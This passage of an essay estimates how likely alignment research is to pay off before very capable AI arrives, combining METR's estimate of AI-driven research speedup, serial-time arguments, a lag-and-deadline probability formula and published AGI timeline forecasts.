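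METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That fits Anthropic's judgement two months earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

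Some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speedup on some tasks would make the whole company only 1.7 times as fast if those tasks used to take a little under half of the total time. The employees may also have overestimated their speedup.

The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain for other reasons. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index of progress covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The estimate is about capability, and nobody has published a similar one for alignment.

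### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares, who worked on corrigibility, has argued that alignment research is short of serial time, the calendar years that a chain of dependent steps requires. In his illustration, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of those into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 divisible person-years, because the four problems still need 25 years.

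Soares thinks that the work of observing how models behave can mostly be split among many people working at once, while theory mostly has to be done in sequence. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without spending years alone rebuilding the relevant concepts. Sometimes a field needs a new generation of researchers, trained on a half-right theory but young enough to replace it.

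Critics objected that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineers can usually divide their work, as they have in wartime. Defenders answered that engineers can do so only once somebody has worked out what to build. Another objection was that alignment may not need a finished theory, because practical methods that work on today's systems could produce an AI safe enough to help align the next one, as long as the methods stayed ahead of the systems' capabilities.

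Increasing the number of AI researchers would affect the lag differently from increasing their speed. A thousand copies working at human speed would still take 25 years on each 25-year problem. If a single system thought ten times as fast, that would fall to two and a half years, provided the system could do that kind of thinking at all.

Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that AI agents will shorten the lag. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods followed the approach of one earlier paper. The 221 attempts therefore offered far fewer than 221 independent chances of success, and the agents were extending the existing literature, not replacing its concepts. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a model judged novel, the agents' ideas became more original than the human ones, but a novel training recipe is still a much smaller step than a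 new theory. The new methods did better in an audit for power seeking but worse in one for sycophancy.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

Nesov argues that slow research is still worth starting because somebody will have to tell capable AI systems what to research. People who have already half-developed a theory can give specific instructions and rely less on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter.

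Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines made such work about ten times less useful, and he also questioned whether agent foundations is the right direction. If it isn't, passing it on could entrench bad ideas in later research. He also suspected that the argument appeals to people who have already spent years on slow research, which may be true but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Other commenters disagreed about who would assign the work. One thought AI companies' leaders would decide, so theorists should make their research credible to them. Another replied that companies sell access to models close to their best, so outsiders could run the research themselves. That reply is weaker if companies keep their best models, or most of their computing power, for their own use.

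Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much of that computing power might go to safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, in one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research and 12 per cent of the computing power for research that AI carried out. Both figures are probably low, because Anthropic classed work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work.

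Chen and colleagues ran a small test of whether human ideas help AI agents do research. They started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, but all the agents could read a survey of published methods. On sycophancy, agents closed 29.4 per cent of the gap with the survey and 20.7 per cent without it, though Chen and colleagues tried each version only once.

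A single human idea therefore had no detectable effect, but the accumulated literature probably helped. This mildly supports Nesov's argument, which is about whole lines of research. It is weak evidence about agent foundations, because AI agents working on it would have no score for judging which parts of the literature were worth using.

### A deadline that moves too

AI that speeds up alignment research can also speed up capability research, which would bring the deadline closer. Rai reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing lists faster progress of this kind as a safety risk.

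Suppose alignment research becomes a times as fast and capability research b times as fast. A deadline that was D years away is now D/b years away, and a result that would have taken L years takes L/a. It arrives in time if L is at most D × a/b, so the starting probability changes from F(D) to

F(D × a/b)

If alignment and capability research both double in speed, the probability that alignment research pays off before the deadline stays the same. Suppose the deadline was ten years away and capability research becomes 1.9 times as fast. If alignment research becomes only 1.3 times as fast, its chance of success falls to the share of past results that reached use within 6.8 years. If it becomes 3.6 times as fast, its chance rises to the share that reached use within about 19 years. The calculation assumes that both speed-ups start at once and that every lag shrinks in the same proportion.

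Chen and colleagues worry that a could fall below b, because feedback is easier to obtain in capability research. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, a model has to make a training program run faster, which is easy to time. Claude's average result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. By contrast, the most serious alignment failures may appear only when a model works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to see whether a fix had helped. Alignment research could keep up with capability research, or gain on it, for failures that a quick test can detect. Theoretical alignment work is more likely to fall behind, since people still have to judge it.

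## From historical lags to a probability of payoff in time

The starting probability F(D) treats the deadline as a known date, D years away. Nobody knows that date, and published forecasts of very capable AI range from next year to the second half of the century, so a funder needs a formula in which both the lag and the deadline are uncertain.

### The payoff formula

A result pays off in time if someone uses it and its lag is shorter than the time to the deadline. The probability of this is the chance that the result is ever used (the share that a cure model estimates) times the chance that a result that does get used has a short enough lag.

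To get the second factor, suppose the research consists of k steps in a row. People finish each step at a constant rate, b, and the deadline arrives at a constant rate, m. While people are working on a step, either they finish it first or the deadline comes first, and the chance that they finish first is b/(b + m). A constant rate has no memory, so the same odds apply to the next step, and the chance of finishing all k steps in time is (b/(b + m))ᵏ. If the work can't begin for g years, the deadline must also stay away that long, which has probability e^(−mg). The full formula is

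chance of payoff in time = p × e^(−mg) × (b/(b + m))ᵏ

- **p** is the chance that anyone ever uses the result.
- **m** is one divided by the average number of years to the deadline. If the average is 5 years, m is 0.2.
- **g** is the gestation lag, in years.
- **k** is the shape of the lag distribution. A higher k means that lags cluster more tightly around their average.
- **b** is the rate at which people finish steps. The average lag is g + k/b.

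This distribution of lags is a gamma distribution, and this distribution of deadlines is exponential. The formula also works if k is not a whole number, although k then no longer counts steps. It assumes that the lag and the deadline are independent, so knowing that a project is slow doesn't help predict when the deadline will come. Alston and colleagues' best fit for farm research corresponds to k = 10, but it describes the timing of benefits, not waiting times.

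### Working the formula

The inputs below are illustrative. The 9-year lag is how long stealth aircraft took to enter service once DARPA had taken up the problem, and the 5.6-year lag is what a 20-year lag becomes if AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast. The gestation lag is zero, and the chance that anyone ever uses the result is 30 per cent.

| Average lag and shape | Lag shorter than deadline (5-year average) | Payoff in time | Lag shorter than deadline (15-year average) | Payoff in time |
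|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, k = 1 | 0.20 | 6% | 0.43 | 13% |
| 20 years, k = 4 | 0.06 | 2% | 0.32 | 9% |
| 9 years, k = 4 | 0.23 | 7% | 0.57 | 17% |
| 5.6 years, k = 4 | 0.37 | 11% | 0.70 | 21% |

The first two rows have the same average lag, but with an average deadline of 5 years, the first gives research three times the chance of paying off in time. When k is 1, about 22 per cent of lags are under five years, and a few very long ones keep the average at 20 years. When k is 4, only about 2 per cent are under five years.

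The deadline also affects whether a funder should focus on shortening the lag or on raising p. With a 5-year average deadline and k = 4, halving a 20-year lag more than triples the chance of a payoff in time, while doubling p doubles it. With a 15-year average deadline and a 5.6-year lag, halving the lag raises the chance by less than a fifth, so it would be better to pick projects that are more likely to work at all.

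Some projects need AI systems that don't exist yet, and the wait for them counts as a gestation lag. Adding a two-year wait to the 9-year lag multiplies the chance of paying off in time by e^(−0.4), or 0.67, if the deadline is 5 years away on average, and by 0.88 if it is 15 years away.

### Forecasts of the deadline

Forecasters predict when AI will reach some level of ability, not the deadline for alignment research itself. They define that level in different ways.

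The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the AI Futures Project described a simple way to estimate the date. Kokotajlo thought that AI made engineers write code twice as fast, that the gain (the multiple minus 1) was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If it doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction, it would take 15 months.

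His colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. He had lowered both figures from what the group's model gave him because he thought the model was too confident. An exponential deadline with an average of 5 years gives 49 per cent and 81 per cent for those dates, which is fairly close to his forecast.

In November the group forecast much shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

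The change came mainly from METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. Since one report moved the forecasts this far, they could move again in either direction.

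*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, collects forecasts of when the first "general AI system" will be publicly announced. According to a Manifold question of the same title, which copies the Metaculus criteria, it must be a single system that can pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which judges try to make it fail. A system could pass such tests without being able to do all human work. In August 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was July 2032, and the middle half of the distribution ran from November 2027 to December 2041. A copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 gives September 2032.

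The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying these chances by the 80 per cent gives a rough overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions, gave a median of 2047.

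A funder can compare these forecasts by assuming an exponentially distributed deadline and converting each forecast to an average wait. If the chance of arrival within t years is q, the average wait is −t/ln(1 − q) years. The last column of the table below uses the illustrative project with a 9-year lag, k = 4 and a 30 per cent chance of ever being used.

| Forecast | Event | Figure used | Average wait from November 2026 | Payoff in time |
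|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, high end | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 65% before 2028 | 1.1 years | 0.3% |
| Lifland and colleagues, low end | The same | 35% before 2028 | 2.7 years | 3% |
| Metaculus question, March 2026 | General AI system publicly announced | 50% by September 2032 | 8.4 years | 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 40% by 2050 | 47 years | 25% |

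The choice of forecast changes the answer about 80-fold, far more than any choice of lag in the earlier table. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts by five kinds of expert and concluded that none seemed especially reliable.

The range is partly due to the forecasts being for different events. A company could use a dangerous system internally long before anyone sold one cheaply enough to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, so the deadline could fall well before AGI arrives by that definition. Lifland and colleagues think that letting a misaligned AI researcher improve its successors would be extremely dangerous, which would put the deadline at or before the arrival of AI that can do this. Someone who expects early systems of this kind to be controllable could reasonably choose a later date.

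An exponential distribution with the August 2025 Metaculus median would put the middle half of the probability between about 3 and 14 years away, close to the forecasters' range of 2 to 16. The exponential fits the November forecast less well, because a constant rate makes a long wait more likely than a forecast concentrated on 2027 does.

### Mixing reference classes

A funder who can't decide which past research alignment resembles can give each candidate a weight and average the estimates. Suppose alignment follows one of three patterns. The first is loosely based on the cohort of medical papers, with p chosen so that about 5 or 6 per cent of results are in use after 20 years. The second is directed research with a 9-year lag. The third is quick methods that companies can try on existing models. All three have k = 4, and the deadline is 5 years away on average.

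| Pattern | Chance of ever being used | Average lag | Payoff in time | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 10% | 20 years | 0.6% | 40% |
| Directed | 30% | 9 years | 6.8% | 40% |
| Quick | 50% | 4 years | 24% | 20% |

The mixture gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 6.8 + 0.2 × 24, or about 8 per cent. Averaging the three lags and the three chances of use first, then putting the resulting lag of 12.4 years and p of 26 per cent into the formula, would give about 4 per cent. That figure is lower because most of the chance of meeting a near deadline comes from the quick pattern, which averaging the lags hides.

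The AI Futures Project combines forecasts in a similar way. In August, each of its forecasters weighted three methods of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, based on coding speed, AI company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but he and his colleagues changed their forecasts substantially within three months. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they all extrapolate from the same recent progress in AI.

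### Updating on alignment's own record

The weights should change as alignment builds up a record. Four related proposals date from 2017 and 2018, and about eight years later companies clearly use one of them, human feedback. By the lag formula, the chance F that a proposal is in use after eight years is 0.8 per cent under the medical pattern, 14 per cent under the directed one and 48 per cent under the quick one. The chance of exactly one success in four is 4 × F × (1 − F)³, or 3, 36 and 27 per cent respectively.

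Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the matching chance and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. The new weights are 6 per cent for the medical pattern, 68 for the directed one and 26 for the quick one. The chance of a payoff in time rises from 8 to 11 per cent.

That update is fragile. If the weak form of recursive reward modelling also counts as a success, the answer is 18 per cent. If the list leaves out four forgotten proposals that nobody used, it is 7 per cent. The calculation also treats the four proposals on the list as independent, although they came from a small group of researchers with similar ideas. And it assumes one pattern for the whole field, but slow patterns should get more weight for agent foundations than for human feedback, regardless of how human feedback turned out.

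A result that already exists but hasn't been used needs a separate estimate. Debate is about eight years old, and under the directed pattern its chance of ever being used has fallen from 30 to 18 per cent. But if it is ever used, much of the waiting is probably over, so its chance of paying off before a deadline that is 5 years away on average is nearly 10 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a new project. This assumes that debate moved closer to use during those eight years, but the medical cohort suggests that a long wait often means people have stopped working on an idea. Debate's theorists are still publishing, so the assumption is plausible in its case.

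### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives no value to a project that is nearly finished at the deadline, but Vladimir_Nesov argues for slow research on the grounds that capable AI systems could complete a half-developed theory. Suppose a project that has finished two of its four steps by the deadline is worth 30 per cent as much as a complete one. With a 5-year average deadline, the expected value of research that would eventually succeed then rises from 0.23 to 0.30 of a full success if the lag averages 9 years, and from 0.06 to 0.12 if it averages 20. Counting partial results therefore raises the value of slower research by a larger proportion, although the 30 per cent is a guess and a half-finished theory could also mislead whoever continues it.

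It is also doubtful that the time to payoff is independent of the deadline, because AI that speeds up alignment research can also bring the deadline closer. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026).

Suppose the average lag is equally likely to be 5.6 or 20 years, and the average deadline is equally likely to be 5 or 15 years away. If the two are independent, a result that will eventually be used has a 36 per cent chance of arriving in time. If the short lag always comes with the near deadline, and the long lag with the far one, the overall chance is almost the same, at 34 per cent. But the chance rises from 22 to 37 per cent when the deadline is near, and falls from 51 to 32 per cent when it is far. This is encouraging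 if a near deadline is the more dangerous case and AI speeds up alignment research as much as the example assumes.

A project with a small chance of paying off in time can still be worth funding. With a 5-year average deadline, the 20-year project with k = 4 has about a sixth of the chance of the 5.6-year one, so at equal cost it is the better choice only if its success would be worth more than six times as much. With a 15-year average deadline, its success would need to be worth only a little over twice as much. A theory that made very capable systems safe could be worth six times as much as a better training recipe, but the formula can't be used to judge whether it is.

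Funding many projects helps less than it would if their outcomes were independent, because they all face the same deadline and fail together if it comes early. With the 9-year lag and a 5-year average deadline, twenty projects with a 7 per cent chance each have about a 44 per cent chance of producing at least one payoff in time, compared with about 75 per cent if they were independent.

A grant may also only make a project start sooner. If the average deadline is 5 years and someone else would have started the same work a year later, that delay would have multiplied the project's chance of paying off in time by e^(−0.2), or 0.82. For the 9-year project, the grant then adds about 1.2 percentage points rather than the full 7.
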